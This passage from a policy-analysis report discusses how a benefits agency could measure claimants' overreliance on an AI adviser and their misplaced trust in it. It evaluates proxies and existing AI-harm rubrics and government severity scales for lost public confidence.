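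In simulations, the slower method produced less error in stated preferences than weighting the measures directly, except when there were only a few measures and objectives. Because the decision makers were simulated, the result is better evidence of how errors accumulate than of how directors behave. An agency with two concerns and a handful of measures still has reason to use the slower method, because most participants in the pollution experiment went wrong even though they weighed only two attributes at a time.

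The slower method also reveals measures, such as complaints, that can fall for good or bad reasons. A director who gives complaints a weight of 20% has to decide whether fewer is better without knowing why they fell. Someone who tries to predict independent judgement from complaints will notice this problem immediately.

### Candidate proxies for judgement and trust

The benefits agency could collect four proxies without writing any levels. The first three concern judgements handed over to the adviser, and the last concerns trust in the agency.

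| Proxy | Unambiguous? | Comprehensive? | Direct? | Operational? | Understandable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited sources opened, per 100 answers | No; an unopened source may reflect well-founded trust | No; only option B is sure to cite sources | No | Yes, from logs | Yes |
| Planted wrong answers accepted, per 100 | Only if claimants could have spotted the errors | Only for the kinds of error planted | Nearly | Yes, but only in a staged test | Yes |
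| Wrong decisions disputed, per 100 found by audit | No; fear also stops people disputing | No; much advice never leads to a decision | No | Yes, but slowly | Yes |
| Percentage who say they trust the agency | No; credulity and warranted trust look the same | Partly; some people never answer surveys | For trust, but not for warranted trust | Yes | Mostly; people mean different things by "trust" |

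Counting how often claimants open sources is the easiest of these measures to collect and probably the worst. It can't be used to compare the director's options, because staff under option C don't send claimants links and option A may not provide them either. Within option B, a claimant who only wants an office's opening hours has no need to check a source, and one who opens a source may not read it. Approval ratings are even easier to collect, but training an adviser to earn high ratings changes what the ratings mean.

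A test with planted errors would measure something much closer to the harm. The agency could show volunteers a mix of right and wrong answers about sample cases and count how many of each they accept. The errors have to be ones that a careful claimant could catch, such as an answer based on last month's working hours when the case file gives this month's. Accepting an error that only a lawyer could spot may be reasonable. Volunteers with nothing to lose may also be less careful than people whose rent depends on the answer, but testing real claimants with wrong answers could cost them money.

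The agency should report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. Suppose a test has 1,000 answers, 900 right and 100 wrong. Volunteers using option A accept 810 right answers and 60 wrong ones. Those using option B accept the same 810 right answers but only 30 wrong ones. The overall acceptance rates, 87% and 84%, are close, even though volunteers using option A accepted twice as many wrong answers. Reporting only the number of wrong answers accepted would also be misleading, because someone who rejected every answer would get a perfect score.

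To use disputed decisions as a measure, auditors would re-examine a sample, identify the wrong decisions and calculate what share of them claimants had challenged. This is better than counting all disputes, since that number falls when the agency makes fewer mistakes. The share still depends on claimants' courage and free time as well as their judgement, and a claimant who knows a decision is wrong may be too worn out to fight it.

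National trust surveys can also miss a loss of trust among claimants, because claimants are a small share of the population. Suppose one adult in 20 claims from the agency, and the adviser lowers trust among claimants by ten percentage points. A national survey would then show a fall of half a point, far too small to detect in a sample of 1,000 people, which has a margin of error of about three points. The agency would have to survey its own claimants. A survey of trust in government generally would be even less useful, because most changes in that trust have nothing to do with benefits.

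Claimants may also judge the adviser by whatever they can see. In *The Construction of Preferences for Crux and Sentinel Product Attributes*, a study of product design, MacDonald, Gonzalez and Papalambros distinguish crux attributes, which are important but hard for people to assess, from sentinel attributes, which are easy to assess and which people associate with a crux attribute. They argue that people construct their preferences when they need them, and a survey of product choices supported their account of how the two kinds of attribute are related. For a claimant, reliability is plausibly a crux attribute and a visible link to a source is a sentinel attribute. If so, option B could raise trust by displaying links, even where the sources don't support the answers.

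### When a proxy is good enough

The agency can use a proxy alone if it knows roughly how the proxy relates to the harm and has reason to think the relationship is the same under every option. For example, emissions may predict illness well when a company is choosing between two filters for one chimney, but if one option moves the plant upwind of a city, the same tonnage will make more people ill. An AI adviser can similarly change how disputes relate to understanding. Before launch, a claimant who doesn't dispute a decision may usually have understood it and agreed, but after launch, such a claimant may not have read it.

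People who disagree about the decision should accept the measure too. USAID's *Metric Selection Criteria* (2022), a one-page form from the US foreign aid agency, prompts staff to consider whether a metric is acceptable to "both proponents and skeptics", whether it measures only one thing at a time, and whether a proxy is as directly related to the result as possible. It would help the benefits agency to agree on the measure with both sides before it has any results. If the adviser's supplier and a claimants' group both accept the planted-error test in advance, neither can easily dismiss it afterwards. The form also covers cost and whether staff can collect the data often enough to inform decisions, and a constructed scale that takes a year of interviews may fail on both.

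Thompson points out that people use an attribute to predict what an option will do before they choose it, and later to compare the results with the prediction. The agency can run the planted-error test on all three options before launch, using staff answers for option C. It can't observe a year's disputes about an adviser it hasn't deployed, so that proxy is more useful for monitoring than for choosing an option.

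On these grounds, the planted-error test is good enough for a narrow question, such as whether option B helps claimants catch outdated information better than option A does. But it isn't enough for the whole objective, because it doesn't show why people accepted an answer or what they do over a year. None of the four proxies is good enough to measure warranted trust, because none compares trust with trustworthiness.

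### Using proxies as evidence for a level

A proxy that can't replace a constructed scale can still help a rater choose a level on it. Doctors use signs in a similar way for the Apgar score for newborn babies, which Thompson gives as an example of a constructed scale. They score muscle tone, pulse, reflexes, skin colour and breathing from 0 to 2 each and add up the results, and a total above 7 indicates a healthy baby. Adding the scores is tolerable because the signs tend to worsen together. A baby with no pulse and full marks for everything else would score 8, but that can't happen because a baby without a pulse won't breathe normally or move well for long. Signs of independent judgement can vary separately much more easily, so the agency shouldn't simply add them up.

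The agency can instead estimate how much each sign should change a rater's judgment. It would interview a sample of claimants in depth and assign their levels without looking at the proxies. Suppose it found that 60% of claimants at level 0, who have good reasons for relying on the adviser, had opened no sources, compared with 90% at level 3, who have none. Suppose also that 20% of those at level 0 had accepted a planted error, compared with 80% at level 3. If a new claimant seems equally likely to be at either level, learning that the claimant opened no sources raises the probability of level 3 from 50% to 60%, because this sign is one and a half times as common at level 3. Learning that the claimant also accepted a planted error multiplies the odds by four, which raises the probability to about 86%.

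This calculation follows Baecher's advice because it uses probabilities to link the proxy to the harm, and the director has to value only the levels. The director might have given source-opening too much weight on a dashboard, but here it barely changes the rater's judgment.

Multiplying the rates works only if the two signs are independent among claimants at the same level. The number of sources opened and the minutes spent reading them would largely repeat each other, so a rater who counted both would be too confident. The rater also has to recheck the rates whenever the adviser changes. If a new version automatically opened each source beside the answer, nearly every claimant would appear to have looked at one, and the old percentages would no longer apply.

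## What existing AI harm rubrics offer and where they fall short

Governments, companies and researchers have already written rubrics for AI harms. Borrowing one would save the benefits agency time and make its scores easier to compare with others'. Some rubrics describe levels of severity, and a rater picks the description that fits the case. With others, the rater answers questions about a system or rates a harm in several respects, and the answers are then combined. The agency has to check whether a rubric covers weaker judgement and misplaced trust, and whether its levels are fine enough to separate options A, B and C.

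### From kinds of harm to levels of severity

One line of severity scales began in 2021, when researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote a taxonomy for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused harm or might have. That first version, which the database keeps as *CSETv0*, gave each incident a single overall severity grade. "Severe" covered a small number of deaths, significant disruption to political interests across a region, and near misses of either kind, so readers could not tell from the grade alone which of these had happened.

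*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sorts harms by kind. Its CSET AI Harm Framework separates tangible harm, which other people can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which they generally can't observe directly. For example, a child upset by a violent video may cry, but the harm could occur without tears.

One system can cause both tangible and intangible harm. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model and wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. Families lost their payments and fell into debt, which is tangible harm. The model also treated a second nationality as a sign of risk, and Hoffmann and Frase class this unequal treatment as intangible harm. They count a harm as an AI harm only if it would not have occurred without the system's behaviour, which is close to the comparison with option C that the director needs.

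Hoffmann and Frase give "loss of trust or belief" as an example of intangible harm. But when they adapted the framework to the AI Incident Database, they kept only three intangible categories: detrimental content, unequal treatment, and harm to rights or democratic norms. They chose these because they came up fairly often, interested policymakers, and were relatively easy to assess. That selection makes sense for people who work mainly from news reports, but it doesn't help the benefits agency, because a claimant who stops reading decision letters is unlikely to appear in the news.

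The CSET framework had no severity levels, which Hoffmann and Frase left to future work. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) added them in ten categories based on CSET's. The scale originally ran from 0 to 10, but in June 2025 the AI Incident Tracker (2025), the public tool that applies it, switched to five levels with definitions meant to be less ambiguous.

Mylius has a language model grade each incident in two steps. The model first summarises the reports and lists the harms. It then grades severity from the list alone, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong grades. The agency could do the same with people. An interviewer would record what a claimant did, and a second person would assign the level without seeing the interviewer's opinion.

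The tool has since grown into the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which covers 1,600 incidents. The initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* now has 13 categories. The project added psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm to the original ten. Epistemic harm is the closest match to the director's worry about judgement, and its addition shows that people who grade AI incidents professionally found the older categories too narrow.

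The tracker grades incidents one at a time, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as labour displacement, an example the MIT AI Risk Initiative gives. This limits what the benefits agency can borrow, because it has to score a claimant's whole year and would have the same problem.

Second, the lowest level, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. This is convenient for a database, where most incidents cause only one or two kinds of harm. The agency needs to know whether option B does no harm or a little, so its scale should have a separate level for no harm.

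Borrowing the tracker's categories would not guarantee consistent scores either. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two expert reviewers reached only "fair" agreement on severity. The available taxonomies also overlap, and according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), reasonable parties may put the same incident in different categories.

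### What the anchors say about democracy and trust

The fullest printed version of the five-level scale comes from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They adapted the work of CSET and Mylius for a survey of experts, with anchors for ten areas of harm. Four of the areas look like this, in shortened form:

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Toxic or malicious content |
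|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most | Moderately offensive content at most |
| 2 Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | "Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns" | Highly offensive content, or harmful misinformation that affects thousands |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression; weakened democratic institutions | Targeted harassment or incitement to violence |
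| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | "Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover" | Coordinated attacks or mass radicalisation |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" | Societal breakdown, or "global breakdown of truth and trust" |

Most readers would agree that the anchors for democratic norms are in order of severity, but the anchors describe different kinds of things. A misinformation campaign is a possible cause of harm, voter suppression is an act, and an authoritarian takeover is a result. A campaign that nobody believed and one that swung a national election both match level 2. Except at the top level, the anchors also don't specify the size of the harm, so a rater has to decide whether interference in one town's election counts as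 much as interference across a country.

The content column mentions trust only at level 5, alongside civil war. A rater would find no suitable anchor for a third of claimants losing trust in an agency that deserved it. No level has an anchor for excessive trust, and the wording counts distrust as a harm even when it is warranted.

The rubric has no column for autonomy. Suppose that in a year 20,000 claimants under option A act on answers without a good reason to rely on them, compared with 5,000 under option B. With no column for this outcome, a rater would have to use judgement and would give both options a 1. If each of these claimants lost $100 as a result, the totals would be $2 million and $500,000, which are levels 3 and 2 for financial loss. Option A would then rate as more harmful than option B, but only because of a loss that the agency can already count in dollars.

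The levels are also too wide for one agency's decision, because together they have to cover everything from a minor injury to the end of humanity. A scale for comparing three ways to answer claimants' questions should have its worst level near the worst outcome any of the three could plausibly cause.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues used this rubric in a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several anonymous rounds and see one another's answers between rounds. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts. The experts considered 24 risks from AI, such as cyberattacks, false information and loss of privacy, but judged the severity only of those they said they knew about, so the number of experts behind each severity estimate ranged from 34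 to 163.

For each risk, experts spread 100 points over the five levels to show how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as before, and once assuming that organisations and governments would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. In later rounds, experts could revise their points after reading other people's reasons.

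Spreading points across levels, rather than choosing one, lets an expert show that a harm will probably be minor but might be catastrophic. A single score of 3 would show neither belief. The benefits agency could ask its raters to spread points when it forecasts how each option would affect claimants.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if nothing changed. With pragmatic precautions, that number fell to five. AI systems with dangerous capabilities had the highest average probability, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues warn that the experts were specialists in AI risk with no record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI.

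They also ranked the risks by mean severity, which treats the five levels as equally spaced. Dangerous capabilities scored 3.49 and false information 3.44, so the two look almost equally severe. Yet the chance of catastrophe was 21.5% for the first and 12.8% for the second. The uncertainty ranges for those percentages overlap slightly, but the means don't show what may be the most important difference between the two risks. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyzes data from the incident tracker, avoids this problem by counting the incidents at each level without treating the level numbers as quantities.

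A more serious problem is the assumption that a level means the same in every column. Mylius explicitly declined to make it, writing "We do not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories". The assumption isn't needed when people compare privacy harms only with other privacy harms. But MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the Delphi study, explains on a page about the results that experts had to use the highest level if several types of harm were possible. If a risk could cause a level 5 financial loss and a level 4 loss of life, the expert would record a 5. The financial column would then decide the score, even if its threshold for level 5 was too low.

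Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in, meaning an authoritarian regime that nobody can remove, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the 1 million deaths at the same level of the scale. They also say that experts may have focused on whichever area was easiest to picture, and that small changes to the anchors could push a risk above or below 10%. They tested the scale beforehand on six experts who thought aloud as they used it, and they say that agreeing on equivalent anchors would take a separate Delphi study.

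The finding about the 18 risks is therefore hard to interpret. An expert could have had a financial loss or the collapse of democracy in mind, so the finding can't mean that each risk has a 10% chance of killing a million people. It shows that experts take a wide range of AI risks seriously, but it is weaker evidence about which outcome they expect.

### What the rubric implies about the price of a death

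Deaths and dollars both have units, so the agency can check whether those two columns match. Level 5 starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion. If the two are equally bad, then:

$100 billion ÷ 1 million deaths = $100,000 per death

Governments use a much higher figure. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $13.2 million for 2023. This value is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not on the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to cut their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death.

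The official figure of $13.2 million per death is 132 times the rubric's. On that valuation, a million deaths would be as bad as losing $13.2 trillion, and losing $100 billion would be as bad as about 7,600 deaths. The rubric's financial threshold for "catastrophic" would therefore be far too low.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the American figure reflects what people in a rich country will pay, while the rubric covers the world. But even with a value a tenth as large, the rubric's figure would still be 13 times too low. A financial collapse might also kill people or cause hardship that the dollar figure leaves out. That could justify a lower threshold for money, but the rubric would then be counting some deaths as financial harm.

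A better defence is that each level covers a range. Level 5 also includes losses of $10 trillion, and dividing that by 1 million deaths gives $10 million per death, fairly close to the official value. The financial range therefore fits the threshold for deaths quite well at the top but not at the bottom. An expert who pictured a loss of just over $100 billion and one who pictured a global depression would both have put points on Level 5.

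The implied price of a death also changes within the scale. Level 4 starts at 100 deaths or $100 million, which is $1 million per death. Level 5 starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which lowers the price to $100,000. In the first draft, level 5 started at $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold after the pilot because some estimates put existing damage above $10 billion a year. They left the top of level 4 unchanged, so a loss of $50 billion now fits no level.

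If Saeri and colleagues are right that lock-in could be as bad as 100 million deaths, the mismatch is larger still. A loss of $100 billion is as bad as about 7,600 deaths on the official value, so lock-in would be about 13,000 times as bad as the financial loss, though both are at level 5. Their comparison was only an illustration, and there is no official exchange rate between democracy and lives. A mismatch in the democracy or trust columns is just as possible as one in the financial column, and much harder to notice.

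### Overreliance ranked 8th and 20th

The Delphi study also asked every expert to choose the three risks that most concerned them. Overreliance and unsafe use, which the study defines partly as reliance on AI that can "compromise autonomy and weaken social ties", ranked 8th out of 24 on this question and 20th by mean severity.

The rubric may explain part of the gap. The study's list of risks includes harm to autonomy, but none of the ten severity columns covers it. Experts who feared that people would stop thinking for themselves had to rate that harm in terms of deaths, dollars, rights violations or something else in the table, or give it a low score. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have had concerns that the rubric didn't fully capture.

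AI welfare posed a similar problem. The survey had no column for harm to AI systems themselves, so experts were told to use the one for human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate. Many found this difficult, and several explained that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and asked readers not to treat its low scores as a sign that it was unimportant. The same caution seems reasonable for overreliance, although experts rating that risk at least had human victims to consider.

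Other explanations are possible. All the experts chose top concerns, but only the 111 who claimed relevant knowledge could rate the severity of overreliance. Saeri and colleagues note that risks outside people's own field may stand out more. The questions also differ, so someone may worry about overreliance because it is already widespread, while believing that it will never kill a million people. A better test would have the same experts score the risk twice, once with the existing rubric and once with a column for autonomy added. If the second score were higher, the missing column would likely explain the lower first score.

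### Questionnaires that add up points

Canadian federal departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire about automated systems that help make decisions about the public. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, up from 51 and 34 in an earlier version. The answers earn points based on the system's design, algorithm and data, and on the type of decision and its impact.

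The total places a project at one of four levels. Level 1 covers scores up to 25% of the maximum for risk, level 2 up to 50%, level 3 up to 75%, and level 4 anything higher. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can take 15% off its risk score, enough to move a project at 29% of the maximum from level 2 to level 1. Each level has a short description, ranging from effects that are reversible and brief to effects that are irreversible and perpetual.

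The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete the assessment before a system goes into production, follow the requirements for the system's level, publish the assessment results, and update them when the system's functions or scope change. At levels 3 and 4, a person must make the final decision.

One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a system that helps staff prioritise benefit claims. The system scored 30 points for risk and 29 for mitigation, and the mitigation points did not reduce the risk score. It was rated level 1, which requires neither peer review nor public notice. Anyone can look up and question this result, which most organisations do not allow.

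The benefits agency would have trouble using the questionnaire to choose between its options. Options A and B would use similar technology and data for the same claimants, so many of the answers would be the same for both. Option C has no automated system, so it would get no score. The questionnaire is meant for deciding how much oversight a given project needs, so the difference between two totals would not show how much better claimants would do under one option than under another.

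Adding points also lets unrelated answers offset each other. If one project gets four extra points because its effects are hard to undo, and another gets four because its data come from many sources, their totals are equal, although a claimant would care far more about the first. The departments that want to launch a system also fill in its questionnaire, so they have a reason to choose convenient answers.

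The descriptions of the Canadian levels mention autonomy together with equality, dignity and privacy, but it has no separate score, and public trust is not one of the areas of impact. The revised form in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) has three mitigation sections, which cover data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. Procedural fairness may help claimants dispute a decision, but none of the three sections covers whether people have good reason to rely on a system.

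A Canadian version of the agency's adviser might not need an assessment. The directive applies to systems that make or support an administrative decision about a client. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines such a decision as any that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. Telling a claimant not to bother applying could affect their interests, but if the claimant gives up, no official makes a decision for the adviser to support.

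### Ratings that people multiply

Many risk registers rate severity and probability from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. This resembles the calculation of expected harm, which is the size of a harm times its probability. The method works only if the ratings are proportional to the actual severity and probability, and they rarely are. For example, if a probability rating of 1 means a 1% chance and 5 means a 90% chance, the rating rises fivefold while the probability rises ninetyfold.

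Suppose one harm is rated 5 for severity and 1 for probability, and another is rated 1 for severity and 5 for probability. Both products are 5. If the ratings stand for a 1% chance that 1,000 claimants lose their homes and a 90% chance that 1,000 claimants wait an extra day for an answer, the expected harms are 10 lost homes and 900 days of delay. Multiplying the ratings treats these as equally bad, which is a value judgement that goes unnoticed.

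Microsoft's harms-modelling worksheet collects ratings of severity, scale, probability and frequency, then grades each type of harm's potential as low, moderate or high. It has no formula for combining the ratings, and a note describes the result as a qualitative assessment for deciding which mitigations to work on first. Three grades may be enough for that modest aim, but they are probably too few for the director, since options A and B could both get "high" even if one did twice as much harm.

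Microsoft's list includes "manipulation" and "social detriment" under the erosion of social and democratic structures. Neither quite matches what the agency wants to measure. A claimant can come to rely on an adviser's judgement instead of their own even if nobody designed the adviser to manipulate them, and "social detriment" could cover almost anything. The worksheet would work well as a prompt in an early meeting, when the agency is still listing possible harms.

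The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US technology-policy organisation, has similar categories but names the director's worries more directly. It lists loss of autonomy as a psychological harm, and in another entry mentions misuse that undermines people's trust in established institutions. Each category gets a rating from 1 to 5, and users choose its weight.

SCSP means something different by autonomy, though. Its example is a system that leads people to have involuntary thoughts or feelings, or to act against their will. A claimant who happily lets the adviser decide whether to appeal suffers neither, but may still have lost epistemic autonomy under the agency's definition.

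The anchors are a bigger problem. For psychological harm, a system gets a 5 if its developers have not systematically dealt with unwanted uses, and a 1 if they have. This measures the developers' precautions, which might not work. The agency could put a warning on every answer and get a 1 even if claimants trusted the adviser as much as before.

For economic loss, SCSP gives a 5 to a system that amplifies existing inequality, and a 1 to a system that partly amplifies it or has procedures to reduce it. An adviser that cost every claimant the same amount might fit neither description. SCSP also describes only the two ends of each scale, so it doesn't define a 3. Baecher's index of flexibility was hard for a second person to check for the same reason.

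### Assessments that leave the grading to the assessor

Three newer instruments set out what an assessment should cover but leave the assessor to decide how to grade it. The Council of Europe adopted one of them, HUDERIA, in 2024 to guide assessments of how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under HUDERIA, assessors should consider how severe a possible harm is, how many people it would affect, whether it is reversible and how likely it is.

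Keeping these questions apart helps the benefits agency. A habit of checking letters might return within weeks if the adviser shut down, while a claimant who missed an appeal deadline might never get the money. A single severity score could hide that difference. HUDERIA supports the Council's convention on AI, a treaty that protects individual autonomy and people's ability to form opinions freely. The treaty also calls for measures to promote the reliability of AI systems and trust in their outputs. But HUDERIA has no ready-made levels for autonomy or trust, so two agencies could follow it faithfully and produce scores that no one could compare.

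Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI system. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it could affect, what specific harms those people might suffer, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. The requirement was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until December 2027. The law calls for a template questionnaire but sets no severity levels.

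The Act classes systems that public authorities use to judge people's eligibility for benefits as high-risk. An adviser that only explains the rules might fall outside that category, just as it might fall outside the Canadian directive. Even if the duty applied, the rights it protects would cover only part of the director's concern. Unequal treatment of claimants would fit easily, but it would be harder to show that a claimant who stops checking answers has had any particular right violated, and public trust in the agency is not a right that anyone holds.

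ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives organisations guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals and society, including its benefits and foreseeable misuse, and on documenting and repeating the assessment. An organisation could assess effects on autonomy and trust, but would have to define and grade them itself. The standard is most useful for the paperwork around a scale, such as recording who approved it and when to review it.

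### What the agency can borrow

The benefits agency can use parts of most of these rubrics without adopting any in full. The tracker's category of epistemic harm is a reason to give judgement its own scale, and Mylius's two steps show how to separate the facts of a case from its grade. The Delphi study offers a way to record uncertainty, and the price it puts on a death shows why the agency should compare anchors across scales before treating equal levels as equally bad. The agency can also ask whether a harm is reversible, as HUDERIA does, and publish scores and attach consequences to them, as Canada does.

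None of the existing rubrics supplies levels that fit the agency's two harms, unfounded reliance on the adviser and the gap between trust and trustworthiness. The table shows how each rubric does on Keeney and Gregory's five tests when used to measure these harms. Several of the rubrics would do better at the jobs they were designed for.

| Rubric | Unambiguous? | Comprehensive? | Direct? | Operational? | Understandable? |
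|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET framework (Hoffmann and Frase) | No; it has no severity levels | Partly; users can add categories | Partly; it mentions loss of trust | For sorting incidents, but not for grading them | Yes |
| Incident tracker (MIT AI Risk Initiative) | Partly; experts often disagree on severity | No; it misses harm that builds up over many events | Partly; it covers epistemic harm but not warranted trust | Only for reported incidents | Mostly; "negligible" can mean none |
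| Delphi rubric (Saeri and colleagues) | No; one anchor can cover very different harms | No; it has no column for autonomy and a gap in financial loss | No; trust appears only at global breakdown | Yes for global forecasts; too coarse for one agency | Mostly; equal levels may not be equally bad |
| Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat) | Partly; the points are fixed, but one total can have many causes | No; it can't score option C | No; it mostly scores features of the project | Yes | The level is clear; the total is not |
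| HUDERIA | No; assessors set their own levels | Mostly; it covers rights and democracy | Partly; autonomy is included, but without anchors | Yes, with time and expertise | Yes |
| EU fundamental rights impact assessment | No; it has no levels | No; trust is not a right | Partly; only where the harm affects a right | Partly; the adviser may fall outside it | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | No; organisations set their own levels | Depends on what the organisation includes | Depends on how it defines the harm | Yes for documentation, but not for scoring | Yes |
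| Harms modelling (Microsoft) | No; it has no rule for combining ratings | Partly; unfounded reliance has no clear place | No; manipulation is a different harm | Yes for setting priorities; too coarse for trade-offs | Yes |
| Harm tables (SCSP) | No; levels 2 to 4 have no anchors | Partly; autonomy has a narrower meaning | No; several anchors describe safeguards | Yes | Partly; a 1 can mean little harm or good safeguards |

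## Writing the levels

Governments that plan for emergencies have the same difficulty as the benefits agency. They want to compare an earthquake with a cyberattack, but part of the damage, such as lost confidence in the state, has no unit. Several governments have published levels for that damage. The agency can learn more about wording from these scales than from the AI rubrics, which barely describe trust. The weak anchors in these scales are as useful to a drafter as the good ones.

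### How governments score lost confidence

Switzerland scores each disaster scenario on 12 indicators of damage, and the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) prints the classes for each. Loss of public confidence in government has eight classes. Six of them look like this, in shortened form:

| Class | How long, and over what | Example signs |
|---|---|---|
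| A1 | A few days, over issues of medium significance | Highly critical reporting, negative posts |
| A2 | One to a few weeks, over issues of medium significance | Isolated demonstrations |
| A3 | One to a few weeks, over significant issues | Extremely critical reporting, isolated demonstrations |
| A5 | Several weeks, over significant issues | Isolated mass demonstrations, even strikes |
| A7 | Several months, affecting confidence in general | General strikes |
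| A8 | "Lasting, severe or even irreversible loss of general confidence" | Groups that organise public life themselves, even vigilantes |

Only the duration grows between A1 and A2, and the main change between A2 and A3 is that the issue matters more, so a reader can see what makes each class worse than the last. The middle classes are harder to tell apart. A3 lasts "one to a few weeks", A4 "a few to several weeks" and A5 "several weeks", so a month of lost confidence over a significant issue could fit any of them.

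The Swiss definition of the indicator includes the proportion of the population that loses confidence, but none of the classes specifies a proportion. Raters have to infer it from signs such as the size of demonstrations. Those signs can reveal public anger, but they would miss claimants who lose confidence in the benefits agency and quietly stop applying.

The Netherlands has scored harm to its democratic system since at least 2012, when van der Horst, Pruyt and colleagues (2012) included it in *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities*, a guide for Dutch officials. The newer rules are in the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), a manual by a network of research institutes and intelligence services. Analysts consider damage to five things: political representation, public administration,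 public order, the courts, and constitutional rights. They judge whether each has suffered limited or considerable damage, and read the class from a grid that runs from A, the mildest, to E:

| Overall degree of damage | 1 or 2 affected | 3 or 4 affected | All 5 affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A | B | C |
| Moderate | – | C | D |
| Considerable | C | D | E |

The overall degree is limited if no affected item has more than limited damage, and considerable if at least half of the affected items have considerable damage. The columns therefore measure how widespread the damage is, and the rows measure how severe it is. If the damage is limited but lasts more than half a year for every affected item, the class goes up by one.

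The grid puts considerable damage to the courts alone in the same class as limited damage to all five items. Some people will disagree with that judgement, but they can find it in the grid and argue with it.

A separate Dutch scale for societal impact describes emotions, behaviour and consequences in parallel columns. Class B, for example, includes fear or anger among some groups, along with hoarding and refusal to use digital government services. When people are afraid and angry but don't act on it, the columns give different classes, and the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid tells analysts to go by behaviour. It reasons that anger is not a harm in itself and can lead to solidarity, and that a demonstration may release tension. This is a good reason for the benefits agency to write anchors that describe what claimants do, since a claimant who feels uneasy about the adviser may still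 be thinking well.

### Fixing the worst and best outcomes

Drafters should settle the two ends of the scale before they write the levels in between. British officials do something similar when they assess national risks. For every risk, they describe a "reasonable worst case" that must be challenging but plausible, according to an internal method paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Otherwise they might compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines the reasonable worst case as the worst plausible version of a risk once planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes.

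To set the top level, the drafters at the benefits agency can ask what the worst year each option might plausibly cause would look like, and how it would come about. A sensible top level is that claimants follow every answer without a reason, even when a letter they have received contradicts it. That is easier to explain than claimants becoming unable to think for themselves about anything, which nobody could trace to a benefits adviser.

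If the top level described a much worse harm, the scale would be as coarse as the AI rubrics. The Dutch grid has to cover the collapse of constitutional government, so limited damage to public administration alone scores only A, or B if it lasts more than half a year.

Level 0, the bottom level, should describe an outcome that at least one option could achieve, so it can't require every claimant to understand benefits law. The agency should describe each level in absolute terms and score option C alongside the others. Defining level 0 as "no worse than now" would hide existing harm, such as distrust caused by long waits.

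The drafters also have to choose a time period. In the British method paper, officials describe slow, cumulative harms such as modern slavery as an increase or decrease over a stated period. The agency has already chosen a period of one year.

Building a scale around one decision makes its scores hard to compare with those from other scales. *A Standard Multi-Attribute Representation of Policy Options* (Fischhoff, 2005) describes this problem in exercises that American states and other bodies ran in the late 1980s and early 1990s to rank environmental risks. Each exercise developed its own measures, which made the results more convincing to the participants but severely limited comparison between groups and left little chance to develop the measures rigorously. Likewise, a score of 2 at the benefits agency can't be compared with a 2 at the tax office unless the two share definitions.

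### Choosing the number of levels

The number of levels should depend on how many differences the drafters can describe. The eight Swiss classes for deaths start with 10 or fewer, 11 to 30, and 31 to 100, and end with more than 10,000. They work because anyone can tell 30 deaths from 31. Drafters probably can't describe eight distinct classes of lost confidence, judging by the overlap between A3, A4 and A5.

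National scales also have to cover a very wide range of harm. The British impact scale is logarithmic, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, so each step multiplies the harm instead of adding a fixed amount. The agency's options differ by much less, so its levels can be closer together.

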